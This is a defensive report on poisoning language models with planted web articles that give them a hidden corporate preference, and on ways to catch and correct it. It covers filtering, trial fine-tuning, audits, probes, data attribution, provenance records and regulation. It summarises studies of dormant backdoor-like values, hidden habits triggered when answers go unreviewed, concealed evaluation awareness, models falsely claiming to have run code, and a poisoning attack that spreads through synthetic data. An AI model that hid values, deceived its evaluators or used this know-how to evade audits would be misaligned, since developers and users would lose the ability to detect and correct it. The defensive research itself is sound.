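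All of these hidden-trait experiments used fine-tuning data, most of it written entirely by the attacker's model. They show that content filters can fail completely on such data. Orrinvale's articles are easier to catch in one respect, because anyone who reads them can see which company they favour.

### Single documents or coordinated patterns

A planted article may be indistinguishable from a sincere one, so a defender may do better by examining many documents together. He and Govindan measured this advantage in detecting websites with machine-written text. With one page per site, their system missed 15.2% of machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human-written ones. With 15 pages per site, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12%.

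The improvement is large but much smaller than it would be if errors were independent. In that case, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of pages would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging most of a site's 15 pages. But pages on a site share an author, a subject and a template, so their errors are correlated. One site that the system wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which detectors tend to misclassify as machine-generated because language models predict its text so well. A filter for planted values would probably make the same kind of error, such as wrongly flagging every page of a philosopher's blog.

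Shared accounts or code can also reveal that sites have a common owner. He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites whose advertising income went into one account. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author, and together they held more than 290,000 posts, seven times the number in the Orrinvale example. Another 32 sites had no advertisements but ran identical code, and all linked to sites that pay for links to improve their search rankings. Someone who read only one of these sites would have had trouble guessing its purpose.

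The posts on those 18 sites show that a small operator can publish on the scale the Orrinvale attack would need, and that such networks are common and usually commercial. Of 85 groups of sites that He and Govindan linked through shared advertising or sales accounts, 24 included sites that were not mainly machine-written. Shared ownership is therefore a reason to read a few pages from each site, but only what those pages promote could justify removing them.

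Copied text is another clue, and a program can find it by dividing pages into short passages and looking for ones that recur elsewhere. Waight and colleagues traced Chinese state-scripted text this way, but they already had the originals to search for. The method would also miss articles that make the same argument in different words. Developers already run such programs to remove duplicates, but deleting the extra copies also deletes the evidence of how widely someone spread a text. Recording the number of copies and the sites they came from would preserve that evidence. Keeping a link to the original page would also help, because the page's code contains the advertising accounts that text extraction discards.

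If a campaign's documents vary in wording and have no visible common owner, the remaining clue is what they claim. Few people have reason to write about the moral outlook of AI assistants and an obscure appliance maker in the same article. A developer could count which companies, people and causes appear unusually often in documents about how AI should behave, then have someone read a sample of the documents that mention each of the most surprising ones. Nobody would need to suspect Orrinvale beforehand. The method would work less well against a government, because so many people already write about governments and AI that thousands of planted articles might not change the count noticeably.

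## Finding a planted value in the trained model

If Orrinvale's articles get past the filters, the developer's next chance to catch the planted value is to examine the trained model. Ordinary tests would miss a dormant value, because it appears only after someone fine-tunes the model, and whoever does so may be a shop with no reason to ask it about lawsuits. Interviews may not help even then, since the charter-trained models' statements did not reliably predict their choices, and OpenAI found that models trained on documents about opposite behaviour looked much alike in chat.

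Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. This is a smaller worry for Orrinvale than for a model trained to deceive, since the articles contain no instruction for an AI to hide its preference.

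### Fine-tuning copies as a test

A customer might accidentally activate a dormant value by fine-tuning the model. To look for such a value, a developer can fine-tune several copies of the base model, each on a different set of ambiguous data, and test them on unrelated subjects. For Orrinvale, one set might contain recommendations for repairable goods, another explanations of warranties, and a third advice on mending clothes, all without mentioning the company. If all three copies begin to favour Orrinvale when they summarise lawsuits, the base model probably already had that tendency.

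Fine-tuning has side effects of its own, however. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that bring out behaviours a reader wouldn't expect from the data, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of the datasets predicted the side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

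The test therefore needs a clean comparison model, trained in the same way but without the articles. For each dataset *k*, the developer would calculate:

$$D_k = (S_k - S_0) - (C_k - C_0)$$

Here *S*<sub>0</sub> is how often the suspect model favours Orrinvale on unrelated questions before the trial, and *S<sub>k</sub>* is how often it does so after training on dataset *k*. *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C<sub>k</sub>* are the same rates for the comparison model. If the suspect model's rate rises from 50% to 62% and the comparison model's from 50% to 53%, *D<sub>k</sub>* is 9 points. If the change is only a side effect of the data, both rates should move by about the same amount and *D<sub>k</sub>* should be near zero.

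Measuring a small preference takes many answers. With rates near 50% and a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer would need about 3,100 answers for each of the four rates to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. A 1-point effect would take about 78,000 per rate. Answers are easy to collect, but collecting more of them doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs, so the developer would also have to repeat the fine-tuning.

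A developer who doesn't suspect Orrinvale in particular must test many names. Testing 10,000 companies would produce about 500 false alarms. Requiring a company to stand out on three datasets would reduce that to about one, if the errors were independent. Looking inside the fine-tuned copies might also narrow the search. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that internal features linked to misalignment ranked high among those that fine-tuning had changed, even when the researchers examined only the fine-tuning data. However, a preference for one company might not have such a recognisable feature.

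Baines and colleagues calculated *D<sub>k</sub>* in their cheese experiments. They found a clear effect only half the time, even though they knew which values to look for and had a clean comparison for every model. Nobody appears to have used this design to search for a value the testers didn't already know about.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

The nearest published method is in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, by Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026). They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how easily it learns. To make learning harder, they update only a random fraction *p* of the weights that fine-tuning would normally change. A model that already has the tendency should need fewer weights to show it. Their score is:

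$$R(p) = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

*e*(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training that fraction of the weights, and *e*(1) is the same measure after training all of them.

The team first gave each of five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model a bad habit, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning. The habits appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard methods for drawing out hidden behaviour failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. But when the team trained 5% of the weights on 450 examples of a habit, the model that already had that habit learned to show it in every context faster than its clean counterpart.

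The method also worked without a clean model, by comparing how easily one model learned different habits. Four of the five models learned their own habit almost as fully with 5% of the weights as with all of them, but this was not true of the other habits. The fifth habit, leaving tasks unfinished, was hard for every model to learn.

Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. A larger Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever found in the model. In another test, examples close to the hidden behaviour were enough. A model trained to be sceptical of AI laws learned more quickly than a clean one to dismiss safety checks and urge rapid deployment. The team has not yet compared the method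 with others in a realistic audit.

A developer could use this method to compare how easily a model learns to favour Orrinvale and other appliance makers. But a model might learn to favour Orrinvale quickly because it is familiar with the company, even if no preference was planted. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that models learn facts sooner and more accurately in fine-tuning if pretraining has already partly encoded them. A model that had read many honest articles about Orrinvale might therefore also learn to recommend it quickly. Training another copy of the model to criticise Orrinvale could help distinguish the two explanations, since familiarity should make both praise and criticism easier to learn, while a planted preference should make only praise easier.

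### When there is no clean model

Developers rarely have an otherwise identical model trained without the suspect articles, and training one at full size would double the compute. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, would need about a hundredth as much. But it might be too small to acquire the value. In the shipping experiments, up to 50 million tokens of documents had no effect on the choices of a 4-billion-parameter model.

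The developer's previous model would be a cheaper comparison if its training data predates the articles, but it would also differ in other ways. A rival company's model may have trained on the same articles, which would make it a poor comparison.

Comparing a model with one that has read nothing about Orrinvale can't distinguish planting from honest opinion. If Orrinvale really makes repairable appliances, reviewers will praise it, and a model may favour it for that reason. The developer would need a comparison model that had read the honest reviews but not the planted articles, and can only create one after finding those articles. Trial fine-tuning can then measure how much damage they did.

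### Audits for hidden objectives

In an alignment audit, people or AI agents investigate a model without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. In a 2025 audit, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective related to reward hacking, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* turns such audits into a repeatable test with 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

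Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 documents describing it. Further training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated openings | 58.0% |
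| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with many generated openings | 53.2% |
| Completing answers that the investigator has begun, with many generated openings | 51.6% |
| Reports from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool succeeded in 83 to 87% of audits of the document-trained models, probably because a model trained on documents will write similar ones when asked to continue a text. This is encouraging for a defender because Orrinvale's articles are also documents. But these models already showed their hidden behaviours, so the test didn't cover dormant values.

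None of these tools gave the investigator access to training data. Lamerton and Roger tested their politically loyal models with and without it. Without it, auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured never detected the loyalty with any of five standard questioning techniques. When they knew the name, the best detection rate was 17%. A language model that read samples of the training data did better. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three it rated most suspicious was, which could still be enough to start an investigation.

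Random samples would be much less useful for a web corpus. With 41,000 planted articles in a billion documents, a sample of 100 would have about a 0.4% chance of containing at least one. An auditor would need to search the corpus for something specific, such as a company the model seems to favour.

Audits can also produce false alarms. When auditors knew both the politician and the conditions for the behaviour, an untampered 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits. Without testing the untampered model for comparison, an auditor could have mistaken ordinary behaviour for a secret loyalty.

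### Test models may be too easy to catch

Researchers usually create hidden behaviours by briefly training a model on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves unusually clear traces. They compared models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, before and after fine-tuning. The average difference indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages.

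An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. But when the team mixed the narrow training documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the first investigator's average score never exceeded the score given for naming the general subject. Broad training on chat data left little or no trace.

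Orrinvale's articles would be a tiny part of a varied corpus, so their traces would probably be much fainter than those in most test models. The comparison also requires a version of the model from before it was trained on the planted text, which doesn't exist if the articles are scattered throughout pretraining. AuditBench success rates therefore probably overstate how often an audit would find a planted value. The naturally occurring behaviours that Kane and colleagues detected are better evidence, though claiming to have run code is more conspicuous than a slight preference for one company.

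### Probes for implanted beliefs

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied them to models trained on documents asserting false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. Except in the most absurd cases, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false. The probes could show that a model had absorbed a claim, but not that the claim came from planted documents.

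The team then trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before then. The claim that a good AI assistant favours an obscure appliance maker contradicts little in a model's training data, so it might be just as hard to detect.

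These experiments tested facts, not values, and a model that accepts a claim about good assistants may not act on it. The tester must also know which claim to check.

Other evidence suggests that probes can miss things a model doesn't put into words. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using ten probes and two other kinds of method. None predicted it reliably, even though the model mostly used obvious cues to recognise tests.

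### Tracing a preference to its documents

Training data attribution estimates which documents caused a behaviour. The most direct way is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody could afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions approximate the result without retraining. For a training document *z* and an answer *q*, the estimate is:

$$I(z,q) \approx \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

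*L* is the model's prediction error on a text, and the gradient ∇*L* shows how changing each weight would affect that error. The formula compares the weight changes that would reduce the error on the document with those that would make the answer more likely. *H* adjusts for how the gradient changes as the weights change. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

Calculating a gradient for every document would take about as much computing as training the model once on the corpus. For a model with a billion parameters, *H* would have 10<sup>18</sup> entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. A developer would probably select candidate documents with an ordinary text search first. But if a search for Orrinvale and AI assistants finds the planted articles, reading a few of them may be enough, without calculating any gradients.

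A dormant value is also difficult to trace because it produces no behaviour before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the estimate may attribute much of the behaviour to the harmless shopping conversations that brought the value out. Each of 41,000 articles may have too small an effect to detect on its own, so the developer would need to estimate the influence of whole groups of documents, such as all those from one network of sites.

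Unlike the other methods, attribution leads to particular documents, and so possibly to their authors. A developer could then see whether a preference came from independent reviews or a coordinated campaign. Outside auditors often can't do this, since having a model's weights doesn't guarantee access to its training data (*What Carries Forward?*, 2026).

### Predicting which values appear together

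A developer might also find a suspicious link between two values without fine-tuning anything. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' choices across 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They then tested whether they could have predicted the changes before training.

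One of the best methods represents a value as the average difference in a model's activations between responses that support the value and responses that oppose it. The more similar two of these representations were, the more training on one value tended to strengthen the other. Similarity as measured by the best methods had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. The highest correlation possible for any method of this kind was about 0.89.

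A developer could compare the model's representations of "recommend repairable goods" and "favour Orrinvale". If they were unusually similar, training the model on the first value might also lead it to favour Orrinvale. Liu and colleagues found that similarities between values correlated strongly across models, at 0.84 on average, so another company's model might serve as a rough comparison. If the two values were close only in the suspect model, the developer would have a reason to investigate.

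This use is untested. The 66 values were broader than loyalty to one company, and a correlation of 0.45 is too weak to establish that anyone planted a value. The method could still help a developer decide which trial fine-tuning to run first. As with trial fine-tuning, a link between the two values might come from honest reviews rather than planting, and the developer has to think of "favour Orrinvale" before checking for it.

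### What to do about a planted value

The shipping experiments suggest starting with conflicting data. Arguing with the model is less promising. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false, had another model debate them, and gave them more time to reason. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, though the least plausible ones did not. An instruction not to favour any company might work better, because the model could follow it without changing its beliefs, but this would protect only the products that include the instruction.

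A developer could also respond by training the model on its own documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with 40,000 web pages, to make a 70-billion-parameter model accept claims that contradicted its earlier training. The developer could add a similar number of documents at the end of training that describe good assistants as impartial between companies, and these might displace the planted claim. It is unknown whether this works as well for values as for facts.

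Only retraining without the articles would remove their influence completely. If the articles appeared throughout pretraining, developers would have no recent clean version of the model to return to. Most developers would probably correct the current model and remove the articles from the corpus before training the next one.

After any correction, the developer should repeat the trial fine-tuning with new ambiguous data, because a model that seems neutral again may still have the dormant value, and a customer's fine-tuning data could bring it out. If the developer has already published the model's weights, it can't correct other people's copies, but it can tell those people which preference to test for after they fine-tune.

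## Tracing and controlling where training data comes from

A developer who finds a planted value will want to know which documents taught it, who published them and which other models trained on them. This is much easier to find out if the developer recorded the data's provenance while collecting it: where each piece came from and when, and how it was processed afterwards. Developers can also use this record before training to decide which text to treat with more caution.

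A good record of one of Orrinvale's articles would include the page's address, the date a crawler collected it, its quality score, the number of times it appeared in training and the name of any model that rewrote it. An investigator could be sure that the text existed by the collection date, whatever date the page displays. The record would not show why someone wrote the article, because it begins only when a crawler collects the page.

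Authors can attach content credentials, which are signed details about a file's creator and edits. The US National Security Agency and five partner agencies recommend them in *AI Data Security* (2025) but caution that credentials alone can't show whether content is true. A campaign could also sign its articles under invented names.

### Comments and changed pages

Developers can start controlling training data when they extract text from web pages. Graf and colleagues, who studied planted comments, suggest removing comments or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. Separate filtering would help because current filters score whole pages. It might also take fairly little work, since 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample used WordPress, so a few extraction rules could cover most cases. They have not tested any of the controls they propose.

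Removing all comments would discard honest text, since people who own Orrinvale's washing machines may discuss them there. Without those remarks, the planted articles would make up a larger share of the text about the company. Removing comments would also leave articles on the campaign's own sites in place.

Comparing crawls over time could show which pages have recently gained text from visitors, and Graf and colleagues suggest treating those pages as riskier. But honest comments also show up as new text, and a new article has no earlier version to compare it with. The NSA guidance warns that there is no realistic limit on how much a page may change between versions, so a large change is not a reliable warning sign.

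Crawl dates may be more useful for comparing many sites. If 3,000 articles about Orrinvale and the ethics of AI appear on apparently unconnected sites within two months, a developer has reason to read some of them. But a product recall could cause a similar burst, and people running a campaign could avoid one by spreading the articles over several years.

### Weighting by source

Instead of deleting doubtful pages, a developer can make them count for less. Graf and colleagues suggest this for pages where anyone can post without an account, and a developer could do the same for little-known sites. Suppose a corpus contains *p* planted articles, all on little-known sites, along with *r<sub>u</sub>* honest pages about the same subject on little-known sites and *r<sub>k</sub>* on established ones. If each page from a little-known site has weight *w*, the planted share of the text on that subject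 is:

$$s = \frac{wp}{wp + wr_u + r_k}$$

With 250 planted articles, 600 honest pages on little-known sites and 150 on established ones, the planted share is 25% when every page counts equally. Reducing *w* to one fifth lowers that share only to about 16%, because most honest writing about an obscure company is also on little-known sites. The model's exposure to the planted articles falls by 80%, which would help more if their effect depends on the amount of planted text rather than its share. But its exposure to honest pages about Orrinvale also falls, by 64%.

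Weighting would work less well against a government because its text can spread to sites that look independent, as Chinese state articles did. A site's reputation can also mislead, because someone who buys an expired domain name may acquire its reputation.

For crawled data, the NSA guidance recommends looking for consensus, for example by trusting an image's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This is a sensible defense against an attacker who can alter only a few sites. But using the same rule for opinions could help a large campaign, since thousands of articles praising Orrinvale would look like widespread agreement. A developer would have to count independent owners instead of web addresses, perhaps using shared advertising accounts to identify sites with the same owner.

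### Hashes and delayed snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the publisher of a dataset provides hashes, people who download the data can discard files that no longer match. This defends against the expired-domain attack, but harmless edits also change the hash, so a dataset of web links shrinks as the linked pages change.

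NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes hashes as a basic integrity check. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries released in March 2026, points out that hashes don't cover changes made before publication. Orrinvale's articles would pass every hash check, because their authors planted the message from the start.

For sites such as Wikipedia that release regular snapshots, the NSA guidance suggests capturing pages in random order, or freezing edits until reviewers have had time to examine them. Either would make it harder to time a bad edit to appear in a snapshot, though a freeze makes the snapshot less current. Both depend on reviewers recognising bad edits, and the agencies warn that subtle ones can look valid.

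Most of the web has no such reviewers and no trusted original version to hash. The agencies therefore advise organisations that can't check crawled data themselves not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. A developer like the Olmo 3 team, whose pretraining mix was 76% web pages, would have to give up most of its corpus to follow this advice.

### Signed records of processing

The NSA guidance also recommends keeping an append-only record of changes to the data, where old entries are never overwritten and the person responsible signs each change. If the database fails its security check before a training run, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the data. These measures protect against tampering after collection, including by an insider.

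Storage need not be expensive. At 500 bytes per document, a record of the 38.8 billion documents left after Olmo 3's first filters would take about 19 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. It is harder to make every program that filters, copies or rewrites text add to the record. Developers may also need to delete old material, which is awkward in a database designed to keep everything.

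A signed record is mainly useful after someone recognises a few of Orrinvale's articles. The developer can then find others from the same sites, including copies removed as duplicates, and identify every model that trained on them. Without the record, the developer might remove the articles from one corpus and leave them in another. The record would not keep the articles out of the training data, since a crawler would collect them normally and the developer's own staff would sign the entry.

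### The last stages before post-training

Text seen near the end of pretraining can have a strong effect relative to its quantity, so its sources are worth checking strictly. A little over a quarter of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix came from crawled pages, which is less than 1% as much web text as pretraining used. Checking those pages would therefore take less than 1% of the work of checking the whole web corpus equally closely.

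Reading all of it would still take too long. At 1,000 tokens per page, 25 billion tokens would be 25 million pages, which would take one person about 200 years to read at a page a minute during office hours. It would be more practical for the developer to approve a list of sites, read a sample from each and exclude all other sites from midtraining. The developer would lose useful writing from unfamiliar sites, including recent work that appears nowhere else.

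This control leaves the articles in the earlier pretraining data, where Tice and colleagues' results suggest that enough text can still affect the model. An approved site may also publish planted comments or articles. If a developer replaces web pages with synthetic documents, it has to check the model that wrote them instead.

### Synthetic data and the models that write it

Planted claims can reach synthetic data in two ways. A model may reword a planted page while keeping its claim, or it may repeat a claim it learned in its own training. A record of source pages would catch only the first. Lineage, the part of provenance that traces how one piece of data came from another, must therefore include the generator model and its training data.

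Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether a model trained on poisoned data passes the planted content into training data it generates for another model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned, then generated the new data by having it answer ordinary prompts. With existing poisoning methods, the planted content rarely appeared in the new data. It appeared far more often with their own method, which places the content inside otherwise ordinary examples.

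The table shows the share of synthetic examples that contained the planted content. The first two result columns give the highest rate among the versions tested, and the last gives the rate when a language model blended the content into the surrounding text.

| Planted content | Existing methods | Virus Infection Attack | Same attack, blended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a politician | 0.2% | 85.6% | 23.0% |
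| A false mathematical fact | 1.1% | 62.4% | 14.5% |
| Recommending one company | 0.1% | 87.8% | 58.0% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the low rates for existing methods to the prompts. A poisoned model usually produces the planted content only when a prompt concerns that content's subject. In datasets totalling 4.3 million prompts, no more than 0.24% of the prompts in any one dataset did. Raising the poison rate wouldn't increase that share, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts. Their new attack doesn't depend on the prompt's subject, and they report that models trained on the resulting data were affected about as strongly as the model that generated it.

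Blending reduced the spread but made the poison harder to find. One detector looks for sudden changes in how predictable a text is. It caught 87% of examples with planted text inserted at random points, but only 29% of examples with the text inserted at chosen points and blended in. In both cases it also wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples, so it would be a poor filter for a large dataset.

These experiments tested whether particular content reappeared, not whether a value spread to new subjects, and the attacker had access to the generator's fine-tuning data, so they don't show that web articles could have the same effect. A generator that learned from articles to favour Orrinvale would probably mention the company mostly when writing about appliances, and text about appliances would be a tiny part of a general dataset.

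The risk is greater when the prompts match the planted subject. Suppose a shop asks that generator to write 10,000 conversations about washing machines. Some answers may recommend Orrinvale, and the shop's fine-tuning data would then demonstrate the favouritism, which is the part of the value that ordinary data leaves out. Orrinvale's supporters would have influenced the later training without any access to it. Removing the company's name might not be enough, since a teacher's preference survived such filtering in the phantom transfer experiments.

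A useful lineage record for AI-generated data would identify the generator's exact version, its instructions, any source pages it used and the filters applied to its output. If someone later finds a planted preference in that generator, other developers can use the record to find the datasets it generated. For many commercial generators, developers can't trace the data further back than the model's name, because the company doesn't publish the training corpus. Web pages are even harder to trace, because many contain AI-written text and a developer usually can't tell which model produced it.

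NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend "real" data over generated data, to avoid bias from the generation process. That advice may not hold for planted values, since a synthetic document from a well-documented generator could be safer than an anonymous web page.

### Building on someone else's model

A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model usually can't inspect the base model's pretraining corpus. It can check a hash to confirm that it downloaded the weights the developer published, but those weights may already contain a dormant value.

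The NSA guidance advises such users to ask for assurances about the developer's data sources, and to consider requiring formal certification that the model is free of known compromised data. The word "known" makes this guarantee weak, because a developer that never looked for planted documents could honestly certify that it knew of none. Users would learn more by asking what the developer looked for, how much planted text it caught in tests, and whether it would notify customers if it later found any in the training data.

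NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend choosing models with an AI bill of materials, which lists the model's components and should include its training data sources and known limitations. They also describe reproducible builds, where the developer releases the components and instructions others need to recreate the product and check that it matches. Reproducing a large base model would mean repeating its pretraining, which would be too expensive for a shop.

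More cheaply, the shop could adapt the agencies' advice on ensemble methods, which compare models trained on different data. It could fine-tune base models from two developers on the same conversations and compare their choices on unrelated subjects. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but agreement would not rule out a problem, because both models might have been trained on the same articles.

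The agencies list fine-tuning among the ways to disrupt malicious changes to a model. It may well weaken some backdoors, but even benign fine-tuning could bring out a dormant planted value, so a shop that fine-tunes a model for safety should test it again afterwards. For both backdoors and dormant values, NIST's advice is to treat models as untrusted components and design applications to limit the damage their outputs can do. For example, a shop could rank products by price and repair record with ordinary software and use the model only to explain the ranking.

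### What rules and guidance require

The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training. Providers must name large public datasets and describe the data their own crawlers collected, including the crawlers' names and the collection period. They must also list the top 10% of domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

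For synthetic data, providers must name any AI models on the market that generated it and give information about any others, including their own unreleased models. The template excludes AI used only to clean or enrich data, so it's unclear whether a provider would have to report every model that rewrites web pages. Someone who modifies another company's model and becomes the legal provider of the modified version must name the original but report only the data used for the modification. A shop in that position could publish an accurate summary that listed only its harmless conversations as training data.

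The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. The office checks whether the summary is complete but doesn't check individual works.

A summary would be unlikely to reveal Orrinvale's campaign. Providers needn't disclose the exact mix of their data, and the highest size category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". If the articles arrived through Common Crawl, the provider would name that dataset but not the sites within it. Comments would be listed only under the domains that hosted them, whose names would look innocent. A large campaign concentrated on a few sites might appear in a list of crawled domains. The Pravda network averaged about 24,000 articles per site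 in 2024, which could put some of its sites in the top 10% of domains, but a reader would have to recognise their names.

The Commission also recommends that providers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether a model trained on content from an unlisted domain. This could help an investigator who already has a list of suspicious sites, but answering is voluntary and the recommendation is intended mainly for copyright holders. The template includes a question about how providers remove illegal content but none about poisoning, and planted documents can be legal, such as an article praising washing machines.

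The US and allied guidance covers data poisoning directly, but it is advisory. The May 2025 version is mainly for organisations that use AI, while the March 2026 guidance is also for those that develop it. The newer guidance recommends isolating outside data and scanning it for poisoning before moving it into internal systems. This would catch Orrinvale's articles only if the scan checked for coordinated opinion. Much of the earlier advice concerns inaccurate or misleading information, but a planted article can consist of true statements and a sincere-sounding opinion. The agencies also recommend monitoring a model's accuracy, which could miss a preference that doesn't affect accuracy.

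NIST classifies attacks on AI systems and lists possible defences, but doesn't impose requirements. The attacks include backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning, the latter of which changes a model's behaviour on particular queries. A preference for Orrinvale's washing machines could count as targeted poisoning, but a value that spreads to other subjects after fine-tuning fits neither description well. NIST recommends hashes and filters but acknowledges that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult. The NSA guidance similarly describes filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe an exact method.

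So a developer could follow all of these documents and still train on the articles. The records the documents recommend would make it much easier to trace the campaign after someone discovered it.

### What developers disclose

The agencies behind the NSA guidance would like developers to describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. Much less than that is public about leading commercial models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, for example, uses such broad terms that an outsider can't tell whether anyone looks for coordinated campaigns or how many planted documents would get through.

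Open projects such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon disclose far more, though mostly about filters for quality. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's sites, a rare example of developers naming a propaganda campaign they exclude. Blocking known sites can't stop a new campaign, but outsiders can see what the developers blocked and suggest additions.

A commercial developer could provide better evidence without publishing its corpus. It could add harmless, marked articles to a copy of its raw data, run its usual pipeline and report how many reached the final training mix. Graf and colleagues ran a similar test with comments, using Olmo 3's public tools. A low survival rate would be more informative than a list of filters, although it would apply only to the kinds of articles tested.

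### Whether to publish the corpus

Publishing a corpus lets outsiders look for campaigns that the developer's staff missed. Waight and colleagues could trace Chinese state-scripted articles through CulturaX because anyone can search it. Outsiders also often know things that a developer doesn't. For example, a repair journalist might recognise invented reviewers praising Orrinvale, while an engineer who has never heard of Orrinvale would see nothing odd.

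The same openness helps an attacker. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their data sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can test text against the same filters before posting it. A searchable corpus would also show the attacker which earlier articles survived, which the developer of a closed model keeps private. How much this helps is unknown. Feedback from the filters helped the team's comments only a little, but it might help more with whole articles, because an attacker who writes one controls most of the page.

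A developer can reduce the risk by publishing a corpus after training. An attacker could then use it to prepare for the next model, but not to change what the current one read. Auditors can start searching the corpus as soon as it is published. The developer could also withhold the exact filter thresholds, though an attacker could infer some of them by comparing the corpus with the original crawl.

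When copyright or privacy prevents a developer from publishing its training corpus, it could let approved researchers search the corpus and count how often a company, phrase or site appears. This would exclude the repair journalist unless the developer approved people beyond the usual AI researchers. But it would allow much better scrutiny than a list of large domains, without letting every attacker check which articles ended up in the corpus.

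Current evidence favors some form of outside access over secrecy. Secrecy doesn't keep planted text out, since an attacker can publish widely without knowing which filters a developer uses. Chinese state text seems to have reached commercial models with closed corpora. An open corpus is more dangerous if nobody audits it, because the attacker may be the only person searching it carefully.
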